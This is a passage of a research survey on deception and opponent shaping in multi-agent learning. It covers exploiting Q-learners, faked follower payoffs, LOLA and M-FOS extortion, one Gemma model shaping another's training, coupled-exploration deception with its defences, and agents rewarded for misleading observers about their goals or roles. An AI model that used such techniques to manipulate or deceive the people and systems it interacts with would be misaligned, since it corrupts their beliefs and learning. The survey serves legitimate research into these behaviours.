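Q-learning needs no record of the opponent's moves. In a simple repeated game, the learner estimates the payoff of each of its actions and moves the estimate part of the way towards each new payoff. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) shows how an opponent that knows the game and the algorithm can exploit the learner. The opponent sees both players' actions, so it can calculate the learner's estimates exactly. It treats those estimates as the state of a one-player decision problem, rounds each to one of 100 levels, and solves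 the problem by dynamic programming.

They tested this in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two Q-learners ended up cooperating about 95% of the time. When a strategic player replaced one of them, it often defected while the learner cooperated, so mutual cooperation fell to about 60%. The strategic player's discounted average payoff rose from 0.104 to 0.205. These calculations give a payoff five rounds away a third of the weight of an immediate one, so a more patient player might find a more profitable plan.

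### Followers that fake their payoffs

In the examples so far, the target learns how to respond. A target can also be the player that announces a policy, if it must first learn what its opponent wants. Suppose a guard divides her time between two sites, and an attacker who knows the division chooses one to attack. A successful attack costs the guard 1 at either site, but the attacker gains 3 at site A and 1 at site B. If the guard knows these payoffs, she spends three quarters of her time at A. The attacker then expects 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 from A and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 from B. By the usual convention, the attacker breaks the tie in the guard's favor and attacks A.

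If the guard has to learn the attacker's payoffs from his behaviour, the attacker can act as though A were worth only slightly more to him than B. The guard then divides her time almost equally between the two targets, and he attacks A for an expected payoff of about 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. Her expected loss doubles from 0.25 to about 0.5.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this model, in which a follower imitates another type and has to keep acting as that type would. The follower can therefore profit only from disguises whose behaviour also suits its real interests. If the attacker pretended to prefer B, for instance, he would have to attack B. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows how to compute the best disguise in general, and Birmpas, Gan and colleagues conclude that learning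 what policy to commit to is insecure. Ahmadi and colleagues also cite Nguyen and Xu, who study attackers that commit to false payoffs in security games, and Chen and colleagues, who study how a follower can learn which false payoffs to display.

### Whether this counts as deception

Few people would object to the word "deception" when the attacker causes the guard to form a false belief about a fact. The word is harder to justify when the target only keeps scores. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that follow-the-leader expresses a belief, because it is the right rule for someone who thinks that an opponent's next action comes from the same distribution as its past ones. The deceiver makes that belief lead to wrong predictions, though one can object that the belief was false before the deceiver acted.

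The deception bonus also rewards simple prediction, which is a more practical difficulty. In the ten-round game, a greedy player that best responds to the target's next move, ignoring what the target will expect later, earns the same 6. Conversely, the player that earned 50 by alternating a and b gave up an immediate payoff to create a false expectation and then broke it, which looks much more like deception. Its bonus is almost zero because it could have earned nearly 50 by announcing that it would play b just under half the time.

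In Deng's game, Bottom never gives the deceiver a lower payoff than Top, so a greedy player, one that ignores its effect on the target, might play Bottom from the start. The target would then learn to play Middle, and the player would lose 2 per round. The deceiver gains 900 only because it spends the first 500 rounds building a misleading record. A researcher can check whether a gain depends on misleading the target by reporting a greedy player's payoff alongside the bonus. Ahmadi's averages for random games do not separate gains that depend on misleading the target from those that don't, so they are better evidence of how exploitable follow-the-leader is than of how much a player gains by misleading it.

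Steering a learner can also benefit it. In an experiment by Arslantas and colleagues with three players who shared the same goal, replacing one of the three Q-learners with a strategic player raised everyone's average payoff from 0.159 to 0.240. The strategic player used the same method as in the prisoner's dilemma, but it would be misleading to say it deceived its partners.

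## Steering an opponent's learning updates

The learners in the previous section keep a score for each action. A neural network instead stores its policy in parameters, numbers that determine the probability of each action. Training changes the parameters in small steps along the gradient, the direction that would raise the agent's payoff fastest. A naive learner follows its own gradient and treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Its gradient depends on what the other agents do, so one of them can steer the learner's next step by choosing how to act.

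Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each firm's profit is its output times (1 minus half of total output). If one firm, the target, produces x and the other produces y, the target's profit is x − x²/2 − xy/2, and its gradient is 1 − x − y/2. The other firm's gradient is 1 − y − x/2. Two naive learners settle at the equilibrium, where both gradients are zero and each firm produces 0.667 and earns 0.222. But the target's gradient falls as y rises, so the other firm can push the target to produce less by producing more itself.

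### Looking one learning step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a general method called LOLA. A LOLA agent maximizes its payoff after the target's next learning step. Let V₁ and θ₁ be the LOLA agent's payoff and parameters, and V₂ and θ₂ the target's.

1. A naive target will change its parameters by Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of its learning step.
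2. If that step is small, the shaper's payoff afterwards is about V₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
3. The shaper differentiates this with respect to its own parameters, treating the last factor as fixed, and moves in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies how much the target's parameters affect the shaper's return by how much the shaper can alter the target's step. With many parameters, the factors become vectors and a matrix. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes this shaping from anticipation, which means computing the shaper's gradient as if the target had already moved. Treating the last factor as fixed omits anticipation and keeps only shaping.

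For the two firms, the factors are −y/2 and −1/2, so the extra term is ηy/4. This term is always positive, so the LOLA firm produces more than would maximize its immediate profit. If η = 1, a single step takes the target exactly to its best response, and the outputs settle at 1 for the LOLA firm and 0.5 for the target. The LOLA firm earns 0.25, which is its Stackelberg value, and the target earns 0.125.

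If both firms use LOLA, each overproduces to make the other produce less. Each ends up producing 0.8 and earning 0.16, less than it would if both were naive learners. Each firm wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner, and *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant". *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each loses 100 if neither swerves. Two LOLA agents lost an average of about 86 each.

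### How LOLA agents learned to reciprocate

LOLA became known for its results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues gave each player −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

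Two naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. The extra term accounts for this difference because a LOLA agent that cooperates more often after its partner has cooperated makes cooperation more profitable for the partner, so the partner's next learning update is towards cooperation.

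Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more. Foerster and colleagues also tested an agent that looked one level further by assuming its opponent used LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that a LOLA agent earned against the same opponent.

The basic method requires access to the target's parameters. In a coin-collecting game, agents with this access made the cooperative choice, picking up coins of their own colour, about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* points out a deeper problem, that LOLA may respond differently to two networks that behave identically but have different parameters.

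### Extortion

A player can also use reciprocity to take more than an equal share. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes Press and Dyson's discovery that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. An extortioner chooses a relationship that favours itself.

Take the usual payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. With an extortion factor of 3, the relationship is

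extortioner's payoff − 1 = 3 × (partner's payoff − 1).

The extortioner enforces it by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after a round in which only it cooperated, 7/26 after a round in which only its partner cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. Against a partner that always cooperates, it cooperates in 7/11 of rounds in the long run. It then earns an average of 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 3.73 per round, and the partner earns 7/11 × 3 = 1.91.

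| How often the partner cooperates | Extortioner's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A learner facing an extortioner earns more by cooperating more, so if it only follows its own payoff, it will drift towards full cooperation, even though it would get 3 from a fair partner. With an extortion factor of 1, the two players' payoffs are always equal. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* identifies this case with tit-for-tat, so extortion and reciprocity belong to the same family of policies.

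Extortion does not require a false belief, because a partner that knows the extortioner's policy exactly still earns the most by giving in, unless refusing would make the extortioner change. People also gave in to extortionate computer players in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. In long games where people knew they were facing a computer, extortion earned more than a generous policy.

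### A game over whole training runs

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. M-FOS (Lu et al., 2022) instead treats the whole training process as a larger game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode of the ordinary game. After each episode, M-FOS receives its payoff and the opponent updates its policy. The aim is to maximize the total payoff over many such updates, 100 in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS learns by trial and error how its choices affect the opponent's later policies, so it needs neither the opponent's learning rule nor second derivatives.

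The table uses the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments.

| Players | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner scored −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated. It then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, and the learner adapted too slowly to keep up. This resembles the pool shark's trick of encouraging an expectation and then breaking it.

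Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS without this lag, against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and plays a nearly perfect best response. M-FOS used a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and still averaged −0.71, which is better than mutual cooperation, so much of its advantage did not depend on the lag.

M-FOS's victory over LOLA is less robust. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimization methods and reported the better result for each pairing. With a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best of many candidate policies, M-FOS exploited LOLA. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, both players got about −1, as if they had cooperated.

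### When shapers extort and when they cooperate

These experiments suggest that a shaper's training partners largely determine whether it learns to extort or to reciprocate. M-FOS extorted opponents that merely adapted to it, but learned tit-for-tat against copies of itself. Lu and colleagues had to arrange the training against copies carefully, pairing M-FOS only with naive learners at first and then gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents.

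*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also found that agents trained only against naive learners extorted them, while agents that also met other shapers moved to cooperation. A shaper that makes its cooperation conditional gives other shapers a reason to cooperate, whereas a naive learner can be led to accept an unequal outcome and has no way to influence the shaper's learning in return. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), every shaping method tested in the prisoner's dilemma became extortionate against ordinary PPO learners.

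LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat, and M-FOS rediscovered extortion, which theorists had described only about a decade earlier. Nobody had programmed either strategy, and the results surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

### Building reciprocity into the update

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced LOLA's simulated learning step with a simpler calculation. They assume that each agent tries to maximize its own payoff and takes an action more often the more it expects to earn from it. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average in that situation. An ordinary learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment uses a modified advantage instead:

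own advantage now + βγ × (sum of own past advantages) × (other agent's advantage now).

β sets the strength of the shaping, and γ is the discount factor, which also gives older advantages less weight in the sum. Suppose βγ is 0.9 and defecting now has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −1.5 for its partner. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the modified advantage is 1 + 0.9 × 2 × (−1.5) = −1.7, so the agent becomes less likely to defect. If they add up to −2, the modified advantage is 3.7, so the agent becomes more likely to defect. The agent learns to favour partners that have treated it well and to hurt those that have not.

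Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the target's policy, LOLA's extra term also multiplies the two agents' advantages. Their version needs no second derivatives, and its extra term is zero at an equilibrium, where LOLA's may not be. In the prisoner's dilemma, their method learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. It still needs an estimate of the other agent's payoffs.

The simpler method can handle larger problems. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) used it in a simulated economy where companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. The method produced more total wealth than the others they tested. They first had to make climate spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise individual and collective interests barely conflicted.

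### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model could shape another's training through play alone. Both players were copies of the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small model for 2025. Each move was a single token, such as "C" or "D", and the players could not send each other messages.

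A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds each. The target updated its parameters with PPO after each episode. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, so it could learn how its behaviour in one episode affected the target in the next. The shaper's prompt included the last round's result and a count of each outcome so far in the trial, while the target's prompt included only the last round's result.

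| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the first game, the target nearly always cooperated while the shaper nearly always defected. This goes beyond extortion, which must leave a cooperating partner at least the payoff of 1 it could get by defecting, and so could earn the shaper at most 3.67 here. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while, and then reduced it again. One likely reason the target did not revert to defection is that a policy-gradient learner learns only from actions it tries, and the target had almost stopped defecting.

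In the last two games, shaping helps the target. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. Pairs of naive learners usually ended up hunting hares, while every shaper led its partner to hunt stag.

The shaper's extra information does not explain its success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one naive learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode, both players still defected in the prisoner's dilemma. The shapers also succeeded against targets with different initial tendencies to cooperate.

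However, the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents. In matching pennies, they also slowed the target's learning tenfold because it otherwise failed to settle near equilibrium. They measured the final payoffs after training had stopped, so the target had no chance to recover. The experiments show that one small model can steer another under favourable conditions, but they don't show how a larger model, or one that could discuss the game, would fare.

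### Corrupting what the target learns from its experiments

The shapers described so far mostly change the target's real payoffs. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) describes a deceiver that makes the target misjudge the effects of its own actions. The target does not know its payoff formula, so it estimates the payoff's gradient by experiment. In each round it shifts its action slightly in a random direction, observes the result, and moves towards the shifts that did well. This works as long as the other player's behaviour is independent of the random shift. The deceiver breaks this independence by observing a noisy version of the shift before acting and adding a multiple of it to its own random exploration.

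The two firms in the earlier example are at equilibrium, each producing 0.667. The target tries producing 0.1 more in some rounds and 0.1 less in others. With a coupling of 0.4, the deceiver shifts its own output by 0.04 in the same direction.

| Target's trial output | Target's profit, no coupling | Target's profit, coupling of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.767 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 0.567 | 0.217 | 0.229 |

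Without the coupling, both shifts do equally well, so the target has no reason to change. The coupling leads the target to attribute the effect of the deceiver's extra output to its own output. Higher output then seems to reduce profit, so the target produces less.

Tang and colleagues state the result in terms of costs, which are profits with the sign reversed. For the target, J = x²/2 + xy/2 − x. Its average gradient estimate is

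∂J/∂x + cΓ × ∂J/∂y + a small error.

The deceiver chooses the gain c, and Γ measures how closely the trace follows the target's exploration on average. Their product is the coupling. If the target explores in smaller steps, the small error shrinks, but the middle term, the bias, does not. In the example, the bias is 0.4 × x/2 = 0.133. The deceiver updates its policy using only the independent part of its exploration, so its own estimate stays accurate.

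Learning then settles near a different point, which Tang and colleagues call the deceptive Nash equilibrium. There, the target's biased gradient and the deceiver's true gradient are both zero:

x + y/2 − 1 + 0.4 × x/2 = 0 and y + x/2 − 1 = 0.

The solution is x = 0.526 and y = 0.737. The deceiver's profit rises from 0.222 to 0.271, and the target's falls to 0.194.

They prove that learning approaches this point if

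γ − |c| × L × ‖Γ‖ > 0,

where γ measures how strongly the original game draws the players to equilibrium, L is the fastest rate at which ∂J/∂y can change, and ‖Γ‖ is the size of Γ. In the duopoly, γ and L are both 0.5, so the left side is 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the condition holds. It would hold for any coupling below 1, and the deceiver's profit would approach 0.32 near that limit. But stronger coupling weakens the guarantees on how fast and how closely the players converge, and leaves the deceiver less room to explore within its permitted actions.

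The deceiver does not need to observe the target reliably. If it misses a quarter of the signals, Γ falls by a quarter, which the deceiver can offset with a larger gain. In a two-resource simulation with this rate of missed signals, deception still lowered the deceiver's long-run cost.

The defences all break the link between the trace and the exploration in the same round. In simulations, Tang and colleagues delayed the deceiver's information by one round, had the target secretly flip the sign of its shift half the time, or had it draw a new shift after the leak. Each defence returned play to near the original equilibrium. The second and third work only if the leak comes before the target's final draw, so they would not help against a deceiver that sees the action itself and can respond within the round.

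### When shaping is manipulation

The two-firm example separates harm from deception.

| Target faces | Target's profit | Other firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| A naive learner | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| A LOLA firm | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| A deceiver that couples its exploration | 0.194 | 0.271 |

The LOLA firm harms the target more than the deceiver does, but does not mislead it. Once learning has settled, the target correctly produces its best response to the LOLA firm's output. The deceiver leaves the target wrong about how its own output affects its profit. Given the deceiver's average output, the target could earn 0.199 by producing 0.632. The deceiver also earns more than its Stackelberg value of 0.25, so its policy would count as deceptive under Ahmadi's definition, while the LOLA firm's would not. The LOLA firm's behaviour can still count as manipulation under definitions that require intent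 and harm but not covertness.

Deception does not have to harm its target either. If both firms could observe each other's exploration and each used a coupling of 0.4, each would misjudge its own influence on profits and cut its output to 0.588. Each would then earn 0.242, more than at the honest equilibrium, and their customers would pay higher prices.

To find out how a shaper gains its advantage, a researcher can repeat the test with an opponent that sees the shaper's next policy and best responds to it, as Lu and colleagues did. Any gain that remains comes from incentives the target understands, as in extortion or tit-for-tat. Any gain that disappears may have come from the target's slowness or mistakes. To decide whether the shaping is harmful, the researcher must also compare the target's payoff with what it would have earned without a shaper. By that comparison, the language model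 in the stag hunt benefited greatly from being shaped.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies LOLA's idea to the target's beliefs instead of its parameters, so the shaper calculates how its actions will change what the target infers. The method improved behaviour in some controlled mixed-motive games. In more complex hidden-role games, where players do not know who is on which side, its results depended heavily on how well the shaper estimated future payoffs and on the size of its updates.

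### Agents that can reward each other

Some researchers let agents influence each other more directly, by adding to each other's rewards. In one design, agents reward each other from a private budget, and in another, each agent learns which incentives to offer. These methods can produce cooperation where selfish learners fail. Chelărescu warns in *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) that they also give agents unprecedented access to each other's learning. An agent may not notice that the rewards are leading it to a policy against its own interests.

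In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that always defects could pay its partner 1.5 for each cooperative move. The partner would then earn 1.5 by cooperating and the payer would keep 3.5, so both would do better than the 1 they would each earn from mutual defection. But if the payer stopped paying once the partner had learned to cooperate, the partner would earn 0 until it unlearned the habit, and the payer would earn 5. Even if the payments continued, they could harm the partner's owner, who would get nothing from the cooperative moves if the payments were only numbers added to the partner's learning signal.

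Chelărescu points out that most studies of such rewards use groups of identical or very similar agents. These studies therefore do not show what would happen if one agent could reward the others while competing with them.

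## Rewarding an agent for misleading an observer

The agents in the last two sections misled others only when it raised their payoff in the game, but a designer can also reward deception directly. *Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) does this with a belief-induced reward, which depends on an observer's beliefs as well as the agent's own situation and action. In the paper's example, robbers head for one of several banks while the police try to guess which. The robbers earn a positive reward if they reach their bank while the police suspect a different one, and a negative reward if the police have guessed correctly.

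The police in this model only watch, and their belief changes by a fixed rule. Robbers who know the rule can treat the belief as part of the state, like their own position, and plan for both together. This is simpler than an interactive POMDP, in which the other agent also plans. But the robbers may not know what the police currently believe, how new evidence changes that belief, or how the police will respond. Ornik and Topcu treat each of these gaps as a separate planning problem.

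### Hiding a goal and faking another

An agent can hide its destination by moving in a way that suits several destinations equally well, or fake a different destination by appearing to head there. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, call the first strategy ambiguity and the second exaggeration.

Their observer starts with a prior probability for each possible goal and expects the agent to travel efficiently, though not perfectly. Let V_G(s) be a score that rises as goal G becomes cheaper to reach from position s. Once the agent has moved from its start s₁ to s, the observer's belief in G is proportional to

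prior probability of G × exp(V_G(s) − V_G(s₁)).

If the observer expects the agent to be almost perfectly efficient and each step has a reward of −1, V_G(s) is roughly minus the number of steps left to G, so the exponent is the agent's progress towards G. Suppose two equally likely goals are each 10 steps from the start, and the agent is now 7 steps from its true goal and 5 from the decoy. It has made 3 steps of progress towards the true goal and 5 towards the decoy, so the observer gives the true goal a probability of e³/(e³ + e⁵), or about 0.12.

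The agent pays a cost at every step, depending on the kind of deception the designer wants:

exaggeration cost = 1 + P(true goal) − P(likeliest decoy)

ambiguity cost = sum of |P(G) − P(G′)| over all ordered pairs of goals.

| Steps left to true goal and decoy | Belief in true goal | Exaggeration cost | Ambiguity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| 6 and 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
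| 7 and 5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 1.52 |

An exaggerating agent therefore does best near the decoy, and an ambiguous one does best midway between the goals.

This observer's belief depends only on where the agent started and where it is now, so past detours don't affect it. The observer also assumes that the agent is travelling efficiently and makes no allowance for deception. An observer that knew the agent's policy for every possible goal could not be wrong on average.

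Savas and colleagues also varied how efficiently the observer expects the agent to move. If the observer expects nearly random movement, it learns nothing from any route, so the agent gains nothing from a detour and takes the shortest path. This expectation removes the reason to deceive the observer, but also prevents it from learning anything from an honest agent's route.

### Computing a deceptive route

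Savas and colleagues describe a policy by x(s,a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in position s. The total deception cost is a weighted sum of these numbers. The agent must leave each position as often as it enters or starts there, which is a linear equation in the same numbers. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve exactly even when moves have random results. A further constraint makes the agent reach its true goal with the highest possible probability.

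If some positions have no deception cost, the agent could stay in them indefinitely. A second linear program prevents this by choosing the shortest route among those with the lowest deception cost. The designer can also discount costs far from the start, which makes the agent accept longer detours.

In a simulation based on real traffic speeds in Manhattan, the agent had to reach its true goal within a time limit with a probability of at least 0.8. It took a shortest route when the limit was 30 minutes, but first crossed town towards the decoy when the limit was 40 minutes.

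Savas and colleagues tested their routes on people recruited online, alongside the shortest path and routes from two earlier methods. One method, by Masters and Sardina, visits a decoy goal before the true one. The other, by Dragan and colleagues, gradually adjusts the shortest path to make the decoy look more likely. In the first study, 320 people each saw part of a route on a map with two goals, guessed the destination and rated their confidence. The routes stopped at 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their length, and 20 people saw each combination of method and stopping point.

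The linear program's routes caused about ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest path and twice as many as the gradual method. Masters and Sardina's routes also misled significantly more people than the shortest path or the gradual method did. Routes from the two more misleading methods still caused wrong guesses at the halfway point, whereas the gradual method's routes revealed the goal after the first quarter.

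The second study, with 240 people, used a map with four goals. Masters and Sardina's method picks the decoy nearest the true goal, which on this map produced the shortest path and so no deception. The linear program misled significantly more people. It did not lead to significantly more wrong guesses than the gradual method, or to significantly more confidence in them. But when people also named their second most likely goal, significantly more of them left the true goal out of both guesses under the linear program.

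Each study used a single map and tested only exaggeration. Each participant judged only one route, so none could learn from experience that these agents take misleading detours.

### Learning to mislead by trial and error

The linear program requires a complete model of the environment. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) start instead from Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after each action. They use one set for the true goal and one for each decoy. Suppose the agent's actions so far have left it 1 unit of reward behind the best route to goal A and 3 units behind the best route to goal B. Their model of the observer then gives the goals weights of e⁻¹ and e⁻³, which normalize to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

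Their ambiguity model considers only actions that make progress towards the true goal and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It ignores decoys that have become implausible, because trying to keep every goal plausible made the agent zigzag. Their irrationality model also rewards actions that make little sense for any goal. Its routes misled an automatic observer more, but some were over four times as long as the direct route.

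Liu and colleagues also showed partial routes to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, people's guesses were close to random even for an honest agent. Early on, they tended to think a decoy was more likely than the honest agent's true goal, probably because the warning made them expect a trick without helping them interpret the agent's behaviour. On maps with three goals, after three quarters of the route, people guessed the ambiguous agent's goal slightly more accurately than the honest agent's, but the difference was less than 3% and Liu and colleagues attribute it to noise.

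In the path-planning tests, Liu and colleagues computed the Q-values from a full model of the map. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity model works badly when agents have to learn these values by trial and error. Each learner practises the direct route to its own goal, so it gains little experience of the places in between, where a deceptive route goes. Lewis and Miller trained the learners together on experience gathered by the deceptive policy, which reduced the average path cost from 1.6 to 1.1 times the optimum.

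They then added a pirate that heads for the goal it considers most likely and tries to capture the agent there. On the grid maps, the results were:

| Agent | Captured |
|---|---|
| Deceptive, learners trained together | 54.0% |
| Deceptive, values computed from a full model | 57.1% |
| Honest | 64.5% |
| Deceptive, learners trained separately | 79.5% |

Deception helped less than Lewis and Miller expected. Some detours made the pirate less sure of the true goal without changing where it went. Others convinced it to head for a decoy that was on the way to the true goal. An agent rewarded for an observer's false beliefs can give up other reward to create false beliefs that do not affect what the observer does.

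Such policies work only on the map they were made for. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, trained an agent on six small grids, where it could see only nearby places and its distance from each goal. For exaggeration, the agent's bonus is the observer's belief in the most likely decoy minus its belief in the true goal. The agent earns this bonus only on its first visit to a place, and loses all its bonuses if it misses the time limit. Otherwise it could gain by wandering around a decoy without ever reaching its goal.

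For ambiguity, they found that the penalty used by Savas and colleagues gave a trial-and-error learner too little guidance far from the goals. They replaced it with a bonus for being equally far from the true goal and the decoy:

1 − |distance to decoy − distance to true goal| / (distance between the goals).

The trained agents also worked on larger, unfamiliar grids and in a simulated forest. A user can adjust how deceptive they are by changing the time limit, and with no time to spare they take the shortest path. Fatemi and colleagues chose the start and goal positions in the larger grids to showcase the agents' abilities, so those examples don't indicate how often the method succeeds.

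### Misleading an observer of many runs

An observer that sees many runs can try to infer the agent's whole reward function, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) contrasts this with path planning, where the agent only has to obscure its destination during one trip.

In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) study three kinds of deception against such an observer. Diversionary deception leads the observer to any false conclusion, targeted deception leads it to a chosen false conclusion, and equivocal deception makes a true and a false explanation look equally good. Each kind adds a term to the total reward. In the table, x is how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, x* is that frequency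 under the best honest policy, and β is the weight on deception.

| Kind | Term added to the total reward |
|---|---|
| Diversionary | + β × sum of (x − x*)² |
| Targeted | − β × sum of (x − x_target)² |
| Equivocal | − β × (visits to real goals − visits to decoy goals)² |

The designer chooses x_target to suit the false goal. Standard methods solve the targeted and equivocal problems efficiently. The diversionary term rewards distance from a point instead of closeness to it, which generally makes the best solution harder to find.

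Kim and colleagues prove limits on how much reward deception can cost. In the equivocal case, let R* be the honest policy's total reward and D the difference between its visits to real and decoy goals. The agent could always choose the honest policy and score R* − βD². The chosen policy must score at least as much, and its own penalty cannot be negative, so it loses at most βD², or a fraction βD²/R* of the honest reward. A similar argument for diversionary deception gives

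fraction of reward lost ≤ (β/R*) × (sum of x*² + 1/(1 − γ)²),

where γ is the discount factor. Since both limits are proportional to β, a designer can decide how much loss to accept and then work out the largest safe β.

They tested the method on a simulated computer network of five machines, some real and the rest decoys. The observer used three inverse reinforcement learning algorithms to work out which machine mattered most. The table gives the results for one real machine and an observer that used a neural network. Without deception, that observer identified the real machine in at least 99 of 100 runs.

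| Kind and weight | Runs in which the observer picked the real machine | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|
| Diversionary, β = 0.4 | 0 of 100 | 98.04% |
| Targeted, β = 0.02 | 0 of 100 | 99.95% |
| Equivocal, β = 50 | 36 of 100 | 99.99% |

Deception reduced the system's reward only slightly here, partly because the system could change the behaviour of decoys, which each earned only 1% of a real machine's reward. The actual losses were also far below the guaranteed limits. For diversionary deception with two real machines and β = 0.4, the limit allows a loss of about 33%, but the system lost less than 1%.

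Raising β, the weight on deception, did not always mislead the observer more. With one real machine and diversionary deception, raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 let the observer find that machine in 42 runs. The diversionary term rewards behaviour that differs from the honest policy, whether or not the observer misreads it. None of the observers expected deception, and Kim and colleagues leave observers that do to future work.

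### Penalizing the information in an action

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018), hide an agent's goal without modelling a particular observer. The agent maximizes

expected reward + β × I(action; goal | state),

where I is the mutual information, the average amount that an action reveals about the goal to someone who knows the policy and sees the state. A positive β makes the agent signal its goal, and a negative β makes it hide the goal.

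Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and the agent turns left with probability 0.9 when pursuing one and 0.1 when pursuing the other. An observer who sees the turn gains about 0.53 bits about the goal, out of a possible 1. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the observer would gain only 0.03 bits. In two simple games, a second agent earned less reward when the first was trained to hide its goal.

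This penalty works even against an observer that knows the agent's policy, because it measures what such an observer could learn. For the same reason, it can hide the agent's goal but cannot make the agent appear to have a different one. Whether an agent that reveals nothing is deceptive depends on the definition of deception, as with the weak defender in the war game.

### Rewarding false beliefs about a role

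In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser make deception part of the reward, so that an agent can plan for later opportunities to deceive. They call their method Bayesian belief manipulation. It assumes that the observer applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the observer's belief in the agent's true role by

ρ = P(action | true role) / Σ P(role) × P(action | role).

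The agent's bonus is −log ρ, so it loses reward if an action makes the true role look more likely and gains reward if the action makes it look less likely. With even odds on two roles, two possible actions would have these effects:

| Probability under true role | Probability under other role | ρ | Belief in true role afterwards | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.10 |

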